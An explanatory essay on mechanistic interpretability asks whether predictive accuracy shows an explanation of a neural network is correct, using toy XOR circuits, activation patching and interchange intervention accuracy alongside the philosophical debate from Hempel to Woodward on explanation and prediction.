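# Is predictive accuracy the right test of mechanistic understanding?

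## What it means to predict a neural network and to explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the method a network uses. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Those numbers encode the method, but they are unlabeled, so researchers have to reconstruct it and then convince others that the reconstruction is right.

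Researchers usually try to convince others of an explanation of a network by using it to predict something. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to "successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)" or to reach other practical goals with it. The review also judges a hypothesis by one test, whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. That test is reasonable as stated, but prediction covers several different achievements, and an explanation can succeed at one and fail at another. Whether predictive success shows that an explanation is right therefore depends a good deal on what it predicted.

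### Units, activations and circuits

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1980s chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams that helped to popularise today's standard training method, describes the basic arrangement. Input units receive the data, output units give the answer, and hidden units sit in between. Each unit multiplies each signal from the units below it by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, and turns the total into a signal of its own. The unit's activation is that signal, a single number for a given input. A forward pass computes every layer in order, from input to output. Training compares the output with the desired output and changes the weights to shrink the difference.

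Their smallest example computes XOR, or "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network without hidden units cannot compute XOR, but one hidden unit is enough. Each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with a weight of 1, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The hidden unit turns on when its total input exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The output unit turns on when its total input exceeds 0.5. If one input is 1, the output unit receives 1 and turns on. If both inputs are 1, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

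The designers of that network chose its weights by hand, so nobody had to reverse-engineer it. In a large language model, a person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is odd by the standards of other sciences, because researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any part at will, yet still do not understand the system.

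Researchers therefore look for larger pieces than single weights. A feature is an interpretable property that a network encodes in its activations, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of many units. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task. In practice, however, researchers typically test whether a collection of parts suffices and don't claim to have found the smallest one, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

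### What a mechanistic explanation claims

A mechanistic explanation names the parts that produce a behaviour, what each does and how they are organised. For neural networks, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide this into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network where it runs. They imagine a vision network that recognises rectangles. Some modules detect edges, others right angles, and a last component checks that four right angles are present. A complete explanation must also identify which neurons do each job, and which activation values stand for "right angle here" and "no right angle here".

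A mechanistic explanation has two parts, an algorithm and its location in the network, and either can be wrong while the other is right. Méloux and colleagues define two explanations of the same behaviour as conflicting if their algorithms differ, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its components, while others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for somewhere it might be running.

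The idea that an algorithm is a separate thing to discover owes a lot to the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) looked back on two decades of recording from single brain cells and asked what the recordings had explained. Finding a "grandmother cell", one that fires only when its owner's grandmother comes into view, would show that the cell exists, but not why the brain has one or how the brain builds it out of simpler cells. Marr complained that such work described the behaviour of cells without explaining it. His informal test of an explanation was whether one could program a computer with it. He was dissatisfied even with his own theory of the cerebellum because, even if it was correct, no one could have used it to program a mechanical arm.

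Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers how hardware carries out those steps. At the computational level, the small XOR network detects whether exactly one input is on. At the algorithmic level, it answers yes if at least one input is on, unless both are. At the implementation level, it does arithmetic with weights and thresholds.

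Researchers already have a trained network's implementation, and they often have a fair idea of the problem it solves, because someone chose the training task. They don't have the algorithm. Many algorithms can solve the same problem, so researchers could identify the problem correctly, and thereby predict every output, without answering the main question of which algorithm the network uses.

### Testing an explanation by changing the network

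A common method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property off a network's activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) stress in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that a successful probe does not guarantee that the property plays any causal role in what the network does. A network can contain information it doesn't use, so researchers have to intervene on the network, not just observe its activations, to learn what it uses.

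Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network and seeing what changes. Researchers usually replace the part's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. In the XOR network, holding the hidden unit at zero leaves three of the four answers unchanged. The answer for two active inputs becomes wrong because the output unit now receives 2 and turns on. The explanation that the hidden unit detects when both inputs are active predicts this result.

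Ablation is less precise on a language model. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations carry many facts, such as that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing some of the activations could make the answer wrong by removing any of these facts.

Activation patching isolates one of them. The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one part's activation with the saved one, and lets the forward pass continue. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. A sweep repeats this for every part of interest. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would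 instead pick out the parts that carry information about language.

The results are easy to overinterpret. Copying a part's activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying them from a corrupted run into a working one tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that these tests can disagree. Suppose component C turns on only if components A and B are both correct. Restoring just one of them doesn't turn C on, so the first test misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the output, so the second test finds both. If C turns on when either is correct, the first test finds both and the second misses them.

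Real models contain something like this last arrangement. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, are normally idle and take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. A researcher who had correctly described the main head but did not know about the backup would have predicted a much larger effect from removing the main head. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

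### Four things an explanation can predict

The least demanding target is the network's output on familiar inputs, of the kind it met in training. For a circuit the standard measure is circuit error. In the version Méloux and colleagues use in their experiments, the tester runs the circuit as if it were a whole network, with everything else removed, and compares its answers with the full model's:

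circuit error = 1 − (number of inputs on which circuit and model agree) ÷ (number of inputs tested)

A circuit that agrees with the model on 95 inputs out of 100 has an error of 0.05. An error of zero means that the two agree on every test input, but it doesn't show how the circuit reaches its answers. The error is therefore much more informative about where in the model a computation happens than about what that computation is.

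An explanation can also predict internal activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer closely match the model's actual activations. A more modest version uses a verbal description of one component, such as "responds to curves", to predict how strongly it will activate on various inputs. As with probes, a match shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

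Predicting the effects of interventions meets that objection, and here the main measure is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. The tester picks two inputs, a base and a source. On the side of the proposed algorithm, the tester works out the value that one intermediate variable takes on the source, then runs the algorithm on the base with that value forced in. On the side of the network, the tester does the same with the activations that supposedly hold the variable. Then the tester compares the two final outputs:

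IIA = (number of base–source pairs on which algorithm and network give the same output after the swap) ÷ (number of pairs tested)

The full definition counts every ordered pair of inputs. Large networks have far too many pairs to test, so researchers sample them at random. What counts as "the same output" depends on the task. It might mean the same top-ranked answer, for instance. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables inside networks, makes this dependence on the task explicit in its definition.

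Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that shows how interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can differ from accuracy on outputs. It computes "a AND b" with two hidden units, which supposedly hold a and b. The first unit actually holds 0.45a + 0.05b and the second holds 0.05a + 0.5b. The network outputs yes when they add up to more than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. If the base input is a = 0, b = 1 and the source input is a = 1, b = 0, copying the first unit's value from the source gives the algorithm a = 1 and b = 1, so it outputs yes. The network outputs no, because 0.45 + 0.5 is only 0.95. There are 32 such swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each hidden unit), and the network's output differs from the algorithm's in six of them, so its IIA is 81.25 per cent.

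The cause is that each hidden unit carries a slight trace of the other input. Testing outputs would never reveal this, because the swap puts the network into a state that no ordinary input can produce. One further training step on the swaps raised the IIA to 100 per cent without changing any of the four answers.

The remaining thing to predict is a network's outputs on new kinds of input, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The explanation "this network detects fish" would predict such a model's outputs very well on fishermen's photographs and badly on pictures of fish in the sea. A tester can compute the same agreement scores on new inputs, but someone has to choose those inputs, and a good score on one set may not carry over to another.

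### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR is small enough that we can compare two rival explanations of how it is computed in full. The first, the veto algorithm, is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). It outputs yes if either input is on, unless a check finds that both are. The second, the two-case algorithm, is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). It checks for each of the two acceptable cases and outputs yes if it finds either. Each algorithm has two intermediate values.

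| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | Veto output | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Two-case output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical. The four rows cover every possible input, so testing outputs cannot distinguish the algorithms.

Interventions can distinguish the two algorithms. On the input (0,0), every intermediate value is 0 and both algorithms output 0. We can then switch on one intermediate value at a time. Under the two-case algorithm, switching on either value turns the output on, because the last step is an OR. Under the veto algorithm, only switching on "a OR b" turns the output on, because the last step becomes 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. Switching on "a AND b" gives 0 AND NOT 1, which is 0.

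Suppose a network runs the veto algorithm, with one unit for "a OR b" and one for "a AND b", but a researcher believes it runs the two-case algorithm, with "a AND NOT b" in the first unit and "b AND NOT a" in the second. The researcher predicts all four outputs correctly but gets some swaps wrong. For example, with (0,0) as the base and (1,1) as the source, copying the first unit's value from the source turns the network's output on, while the researcher's algorithm predicts that it stays off. Across all 16 pairs, the predictions match the network's output on 10 for each unit, so the IIA is 62.5 per cent for each.

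That is a failing score, but it is well above zero for an explanation that has the algorithm wrong, and explanations of real networks rarely score perfectly. A middling IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong explanation would have scored. Even a perfect score doesn't identify a unique algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues found perfect scores for two different XOR algorithms within one small network.

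### Wrong but predictive, right but unpredictive

An explanation can predict a network's outputs well and still be wrong about its mechanism, as the imaginary researcher shows. We don't yet know how far this problem persists as the prediction targets become more demanding, or how often it arises in networks that people care about. A wrong mechanism is unacceptable to a realist, who wants a model to describe what exists, but can be acceptable to an instrumentalist, who wants a model only to predict observations.

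An explanation can identify the right parts of a network and their roles and still predict badly. The mechanism of the hand-built network of Rumelhart and colleagues is not in doubt. If both inputs are set to 0.7, someone who knows the algorithm and rounds 0.7 up to 1 will predict that the output is off, because both inputs are on. But the hidden unit receives 1.4, just below its threshold of 1.5, so it stays off and doesn't inhibit the output unit. The output unit also receives 1.4 and turns on. The prediction is wrong because the explanation left out the thresholds. It is fair to reply that an explanation without the thresholds was never fully right, but adding every such number would turn the explanation back into the network, which predicts its own behavior perfectly but isn't illuminating.

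## Philosophical arguments on whether explaining is the same as predicting

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers of science held that explaining an event and predicting it were the same reasoning, done at different times. If that were true, predictive accuracy would be close to an ideal test of understanding, because any sound prediction would also be an explanation. Most philosophers had given up this view by the late 1960s, and several of their reasons apply to circuits in neural networks as well as to diseases and the weather.

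### The deductive-nomological model

If someone dips a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and leaves more room for the mercury, whose level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the level rises. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats this account as a typical scientific explanation and asks what such an explanation consists of.

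They found two kinds of statement in it. Some describe particular conditions: the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is now in hot water. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together these statements logically imply that the mercury will fall and then rise. The general pattern is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "to do with laws"):

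- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (the particular conditions)
- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (the general laws)
- therefore E (a description of the event)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for a sound explanation. A description of what is being explained must follow deductively from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must fail without them. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. The premises must also be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for the premises, not their truth, but then an account could be a correct explanation for years and stop being one when new evidence came in. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct.

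The requirement about laws rules out some deductions that don't explain anything, as Hempel showed in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Suppose that every member of a certain school board in 1964 is bald. We can deduce that Harry Smith, a member, is bald, but we haven't explained his baldness. The generalisation is true only by accident, so we can't infer from it that a man with hair would go bald if he joined the board. But we can use the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure to infer what a gas would have done if someone had heated it. Hempel admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily define the difference between laws and accidental generalisations. The difference matters for neural networks too, since a regularity that holds across every input in a test set might be a law of the network's behaviour or might be an accidental generalisation.

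The pattern is the same whether or not E has happened yet. We explain E when we know it occurred and then look for conditions and laws that imply it, and we predict E when we derive it from known conditions and laws before it occurs. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, if known in time, "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon". This claim became known as the symmetry thesis.

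Hempel later split the thesis into two claims, which face different objections. The first is that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, and the second is that every adequate prediction could have been an explanation. He defended the first as sound but left the second as an open question. For interpretability, the first claim would justify rejecting an account because it doesn't predict well, and the second would justify trusting an account because it does.

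One of his good examples is Galileo's work on cannon fire. Gunners had learned from experience that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo explained this by deriving it from his laws of motion, and he used the same laws to predict something that perhaps nobody had observed, that two shots have the same range if one is aimed as far above 45 degrees as the other is below it. But the example also suggests an objection. The gunners could already predict which elevation was best without being able to explain it, and Galileo has one of his characters remark that understanding why is worth far more than merely knowing it.

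### Predictions that don't explain

When a barometer's reading drops sharply, a storm is likely. Salmon was one of the main participants in the debate, and in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of it, he asks us to suppose that this is a strict law. We can then deduce the storm from the law and the reading, and the deduction fits the deductive-nomological model. Yet the reading doesn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both, and one effect of a common cause doesn't explain another.

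A probe on a neural network can be like the barometer. Its reading may predict the output very reliably because both depend on an earlier computation, even if the part of the network it reads doesn't influence the output.

Sylvain Bromberger, a philosopher who worked on the logic of why-questions, supplied an even simpler case. A vertical flagpole of height h stands on level ground, the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, and the shadow has length s. Because light travels in straight lines,

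s = h ÷ tan θ, and therefore h = s × tan θ

If a pole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, we can calculate that the pole's shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and most people accept that calculation as an explanation of the shadow's length. We can use the same law to calculate the pole's height from its shadow just as accurately, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow. The pole causes the shadow, and the equations don't show the direction of causation.

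Requiring the conditions to come before the event would solve only some of the model's problems. Salmon notes that Hempel considered such a rule and declined to adopt it. The rule would exclude cases such as an astronomer deducing a lunar eclipse from the positions of the earth, sun and moon a week later. But it wouldn't exclude the barometer, whose reading drops before the storm arrives, and it doesn't identify what is wrong with the flagpole example.

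Bromberger tried a different repair. The period of a simple pendulum depends on its length, so we can calculate either from the other, but only the length seems to explain the period. Bromberger noticed that "no pendulum has this period unless its string has this length" is true (for a given strength of gravity), but "no pendulum has a string of this length unless it swings with this period" is false, because a motionless pendulum can have a string of the same length. He based a technical proposal on that difference. According to Salmon, the proposal failed under later criticism, but the motionless pendulum is still a good clue because it amounts to asking what happens to the length if somebody stops the swing.

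Other predictions fail to explain because they cite something irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives Salmon's example of a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so we can validly deduce that he won't and predict it with perfect accuracy, even though the pills have nothing to do with the outcome.

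Hempel discussed a medical case much like the barometer. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early symptom of measles. They reliably predict the fever that follows but don't explain it. Hempel replied that we may be reluctant to call the spots an explanation because we doubt that the generalisation linking them to the fever is really a law. Injecting a little of the virus locally might, for example, produce the spots without the fever. This is a fair answer about measles, but it doesn't extend to the flagpole, because the law about the path of light is well established.

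Hempel also considered predictions that use no law. A long record of tosses of one coin is a reasonable basis for predicting the proportion of heads in the next thousand, but it doesn't explain why the coin lands as it does. He replied that, on some theories of statistics, such a prediction tacitly assumes a general law about the coin and so may be an incomplete explanation. He left the question open because those theories were disputed. A few philosophers continued to defend the claim that predictions explain. *Critical Analysis of the Thesis of the Symmetry Between Explanation and Prediction* (1980), a doctoral dissertation, rejected the barometer as a counterexample, arguing that laws about indicators have explanatory power of their own. Most people would find this hard to accept without an account of why changing a barometer's reading doesn't change the weather.

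### Explanations that don't predict

The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the best-known counterexample to the claim that whatever explains an event could also have been used to predict it. Paresis, a form of paralysis and dementia, occurs only in people who have had syphilis, so Scriven argued that a patient's earlier syphilis explains the paresis. However, only a small percentage of people with syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about the infection should have predicted that this patient would not develop paresis.

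Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis, because paresis so rarely follows. He compared it to the Irish sweepstakes, which only ticket holders can win, though buying a ticket doesn't explain why a particular man won. The analogy is less damaging to Scriven than it looks, because the ticket does explain why the winner won while his neighbour, who had no ticket, didn't. It just doesn't explain why he won while thousands of other ticket holders lost. Syphilis likewise explains why this patient has paresis when an uninfected neighbour doesn't, but not why most other infected people are spared. Whether the explanation seems adequate depends on which comparison the questioner had in mind. Similarly, a circuit in a neural network could explain why a model answers "Rome" and not "Paris" without explaining why it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and not 0.6.

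Hempel also had a more constructive reply, using the example of skin cancer. Intense ultraviolet radiation often doesn't cause cancer, so exposure alone doesn't predict it. But if some people are radiation-sensitive, meaning that they will develop cancer if exposed, then when an exposed person develops cancer, we have grounds to add the premise that this person was radiation-sensitive. With that premise, the explanation implies the cancer, and it would have predicted it if someone had known about the sensitivity in advance. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the event being explained is an indispensable part of our evidence for one of the premises.

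Hempel treated two more of Scriven's examples in the same way. In one, a man kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy, but only the killing shows that the jealousy was strong enough to make him kill. In the other, metal fatigue causes a bridge to collapse, and only the collapse shows how bad the fatigue was. In each case, the explanation would have predicted the event if people had known all of its premises beforehand. They didn't know them, and perhaps couldn't have, but Hempel attributed this to the limits of knowledge at the time and didn't think it refuted the conditional claim.

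Self-evidencing explanations can be sound. Astronomers infer which elements are in a star's atmosphere from the dark lines in its spectrum, and then explain the lines by the elements. This works because independent physics connects the elements to the lines. Without such independent support, the reply makes it very easy to defend the claim that explanations predict, because any explanation can be turned into a prediction by adding an unseen factor that was "strong enough", with the result as the only evidence for that factor. A researcher does this when they explain a network's odd answer by saying that some component must have been unusually influential on that input, but have no way to measure the influence separately.

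Scriven's other argument was that evolutionary theory explains the past but isn't meant to make predictions. Stephen Toulmin, another philosopher of the period, similarly argued that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict the appearance of a new species, yet many competent scientists thought it had great explanatory power. Hempel answered by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story includes the appearance and extinction of the dinosaurs but doesn't explain either. The theory can help explain the extinction, but only together with many hypotheses about the dinosaurs' environment and competitors. If those hypotheses were specific enough to explain the extinction, even as merely probable, they would also have been specific enough to predict it with the same probability. He thought people overestimated how much of the detail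 of evolution the theory explains.

Hempel's replies all rest on the principle that an acceptable answer to "why did X happen?" must show that X was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. It follows that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction. Hempel himself said this is almost trivially true of deductive-nomological explanations, since their premises imply the event. So this half of the symmetry thesis, which he defended more firmly than the other, was secure largely because he had built it into his definition of an adequate explanation, and critics could reject that definition.

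### From expecting an event to tracing its causes

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon credits the philosopher Peter Railton with seeing that Hempel had combined two separate demands. An explanation should show that the event happened in accordance with laws, and it should show that the event was to be expected. An event can meet the first demand without meeting the second. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so a given radon atom has less than a 1 per cent chance of decaying in the next hour. If it does decay in that hour, nobody should have expected it, even though physicists know the law that governs the decay and believe there is nothing further to find out. Railton and Salmon thought it better to drop the demand that the event be expected. On their view, an explanation uses laws to show how an event fits into the patterns of the world, however improbable the event was.

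Salmon's first alternative to Hempel, the statistical relevance model of 1971, says that an explanation should list the factors that change the probability of the event. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a population A if

P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A)

On Salmon's model, birth control pills don't help to explain why a man fails to become pregnant, because his probability of pregnancy is 0 with or without them. Syphilis does help to explain paresis, because it raises the probability from zero to something small, so an explanation need not make its event likely. Suppose that half of all patients with a streptococcus infection recover quickly, but only one in ten untreated patients with a penicillin-resistant strain do. If one patient in this second group recovers quickly, a full explanation includes the fact that the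 patient belonged to the group and had a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The same information would have explained a slow recovery. Salmon accepted this, though he knew that many people would find it odd for one explanation to serve for two opposite outcomes.

A more serious defect of the model was that very different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. If B causes both A and C, then A and C tend to occur together, but A gives no further information about C to someone who already knows about B. The same is true if A causes B and B causes C. We therefore can't tell from the probabilities whether A is a cause of C or only another effect of B, which is the distinction we needed to make in the barometer example.

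By 1984 Salmon had turned to causal processes, which he defined as processes that can carry a mark. If we scuff a moving baseball, the scuff travels with the ball. If we hold up a hand to distort the edge of a moving shadow, the distortion disappears once the shadow has moved past the hand, so the shadow isn't a causal process. On Salmon's account, we explain an event by tracing the processes that led up to it and the points where they collided and changed one another. This is close to what people intuitively want from a mechanism, but tracing a process isn't enough to show which of its properties matter. A scuffed ball carries its scuff and its momentum to a window, but only the momentum breaks the glass. Similarly, following a signal from one layer of a network to another doesn't show which part of the signal the later layer uses.

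James Woodward (2003) argued in *Making Things Happen* that an explanation has to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, known as interventionism, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Sawing the flagpole in half shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering a lamp behind the pole doesn't change the pole. Holding the barometer's needle in place doesn't stop the storm, and stopping the pendulum doesn't alter its string. If doctors had cured the patient of syphilis early, paresis would not have developed, so the infection is part of the explanation for the paresis even though it was a poor basis for predicting it.

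Interventionism also relies less on laws than Hempel's account does. For Woodward, a relationship can explain even if it has exceptions, so long as it continues to hold under some range of interventions. Biologists, for example, rely on Mendel's rule that each of two variants of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell, though the rule has known exceptions. This standard suits neural networks, where researchers rarely find a rule about a component that holds on every input.

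Prediction still matters on the interventionist account, because an explanation lets us predict what will happen if somebody changes something. The barometer and the flagpole's shadow are counterexamples only if we limit prediction to what we would passively observe. Someone who believed that barometers cause storms would predict the weather well until they tried to prevent a storm by tampering with a barometer. Ablation and patching are popular in interpretability because they test predictions about interventions.

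Predicting and explaining still differ on the interventionist view, as Galileo's gunners show. They could change a gun's elevation and say roughly how the range would change. An interventionist can grant that they had a shallow explanation, since they knew what one kind of change would do. Galileo could answer many more questions about the effects of changes, including some about elevations that no one had tried. On this view understanding comes in degrees, and an explanation is deeper when it lets people correctly answer questions about more kinds of change.

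### Why observation alone cannot identify the cause

An example with two coins supports the claim that observations leave causes undetermined. Suppose X is a fair coin, and Y copies X 90 per cent of the time and shows the opposite otherwise. Both coins show 1 in 45 per cent of trials and 0 in another 45 per cent, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5 per cent. If Y is instead the fair coin and X copies it 90 per cent of the time, the four frequencies are the same. An observer therefore cannot tell from any record of the coins, however long, which arrangement produced it, but in both cases someone who sees X can predict Y with 90 per cent accuracy.

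The two arrangements give different results if we place X on the table by hand so that it shows 1. In the first, Y copies X and shows 1 with probability 0.9. In the reverse arrangement, X does not affect Y, so Y still shows 1 with probability 0.5.

The same frequencies can also arise from a common cause, as in the barometer case. Suppose X and Y each independently copy a hidden fair coin Z with probability 0.947. They agree when both match Z or both differ from it, which happens with probability 0.947² + 0.053², or about 0.9. In this arrangement, forcing X or Y to take a particular value has no effect on the other.

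| Arrangement | How often X and Y agree | Chance that Y = 1 if we force X = 1 | Chance that X = 1 if we force Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X copies Y | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both copy Z | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The theorem concerns computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of questions into three layers. The lowest layer covers what we would observe, such as how often Y is 1 when X is 1. The middle layer covers what would happen if we intervened, such as how often Y would be 1 if we forced X to be 1. The top layer covers counterfactuals about particular cases, such as whether Y would have been 0 on this occasion if X had been 0. The theorem states that for almost every causal system, the complete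 answers at one layer do not determine all the answers at the layer above. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random would be an exception with probability zero.

Experiments don't settle everything either, as another coin example shows. Suppose that in one system Y is an independent fair coin, unaffected by X. In a second system, a hidden fair coin determines on each trial whether Y copies X or shows its opposite. Whatever value we force on X, Y shows 1 half the time in both systems, so every experiment that counts outcomes after setting X gives the same result for both. But the systems differ in what would have happened on a particular trial. Suppose X and Y both showed 1. If X had been 0 instead, Y would still have shown 1 in the first system but would have shown 0 in the second, where it must have been copying X on that trial.

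Observation can still help us find causes, even given the theorem. If we already know that nothing hidden affects both coins and that Y can't influence X, we can infer from the observed 90 per cent what forcing X would do. But the theorem implies that this prior knowledge must come from somewhere other than the frequencies.

Researchers who study neural networks are better placed than most scientists to test explanations. They can rerun a single case with one unit changed and compute the exact result, and nothing about the network's units is hidden as Z was. But if they test an explanation only against outputs and recorded activations, they lose that advantage and face the coin watcher's problem. Interventions are a stronger test, although an explanation can still predict the result of an intervention for the wrong reason.

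### The case for prediction

None of these arguments makes prediction unimportant, and some philosophers think the reaction against Hempel went too far. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), points to a small piece of evidence for how far it went. The 1948 paper said that potential predictive force gives scientific explanation its importance, but Hempel left out the paragraph containing this claim when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

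Douglas thinks the symmetry thesis was wrong to require that an explanation predict the very event it explains. She requires only that an explanation help people think of new predictions, which they can then test. Evolutionary theory easily meets this requirement. It may not have been able to predict the dinosaurs, but we can use it to predict which fossils we will find in rocks of a given age, how similar the genes of different species should be, and that nobody will dig up a human skeleton alongside a *Tyrannosaurus*. A just-so story about how the leopard got its spots fails because it leads to no new predictions, or to ones that quickly turn out wrong.

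Douglas's account also answers an old puzzle about why anyone who can already predict everything would want explanations. The puzzle usually involves a demon who knows the position of every particle in the universe. An interpretability researcher is in a similar position with a single network, because running it perfectly predicts its output on any input. Douglas answers that people, unlike demons, have limited minds, so we need explanations to work out what a complicated system will do without following every detail. But hindsight and overconfidence can make us feel we understand something just as well as a correct account can, so we use predictions to check whether we do.

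If this is right, it matters that the predictions are new. Douglas separates prediction from accommodation, which means fitting a theory to evidence that its author already had. A claim about an undiscovered fossil is a prediction, even though the animal died long ago, because the author didn't have the evidence when making the claim. She adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that scientists can fudge a theory to fit the evidence, perhaps without noticing, only if they already know that evidence.

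Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identified the problem more precisely as overfitting, which means tailoring a theory so closely to the data that it captures accidental noise as well as the underlying pattern. For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x, and we measure y at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 with errors of +1, −1, +1 and −1. We record 2, 1, 4 and 3.

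The best-fitting straight line is y = 1 + 0.6x. It misses every point, two of them by 1.2. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, enough to pass through all four points exactly, so it is far more accurate on the data in hand. At x = 5, where the true value is 5, the line predicts 4 and the cubic predicts −10. The cubic could have fitted any four values exactly, so its perfect fit to the old data gave us almost no information.

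Hitchcock and Sober suggested that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting, so prediction does not always count for more. A good fit to old data may be just as convincing if we can see that the theorist did guard against it, for example by penalising theories with more adjustable parts. A successful new prediction is evidence that a theory isn't overfitted when we can't see how the theory came about. A researcher who searches through thousands of possible circuits for one that matches a network's answers on a hundred prompts has a lot of freedom to overfit, so it is reasonable to ask for a test on new prompts before believing the result.

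Fresh data protects against mistaking noise for a pattern, but a real pattern can still be mistaken for a cause. The barometer will still predict storms next year, and in the two-coin example, someone who thinks X drives Y will still be right 90 per cent of the time on new tosses, even if X is copying Y.

### What argument alone settles

Argument is enough to show that predicting well from observation isn't the same as explaining. One clear counterexample refutes a general claim, and in the coin example the frequencies are equal by simple arithmetic. No later experiment on neural networks could restore the claim that every accurate prediction is an explanation.

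Whether every explanation must predict depends partly on what we call an explanation. People who agree with Hempel that an explanation should make its event expectable will say that syphilis is at most a fragment of an explanation of paresis. Others will accept it as a limited kind of explanation. Even on this more permissive view, an explanation can be refuted, because anyone who names a cause is committed to some claim about what would happen if the cause were different. If that claim fails, either the explanation or another assumption is wrong. Hempel pointed out that even a forecast of Mars's position assumes that no unexpected comet will hit the planet in the meantime. Similarly, a prediction about a network may fail because of a wrong assumption about the inputs or a backup component that nobody knew about.

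Philosophical argument can't establish how often a wrong account of a mechanism still predicts well, so that question has to be settled by evidence. Philosophers chose the barometer and the flagpole because everyone already knows the right answer about them. In serious research, a wrong account may nearly always make a false prediction before long, in which case predictive success would be a good guide in practice despite the counterexamples. But wrong accounts may also often survive for decades.

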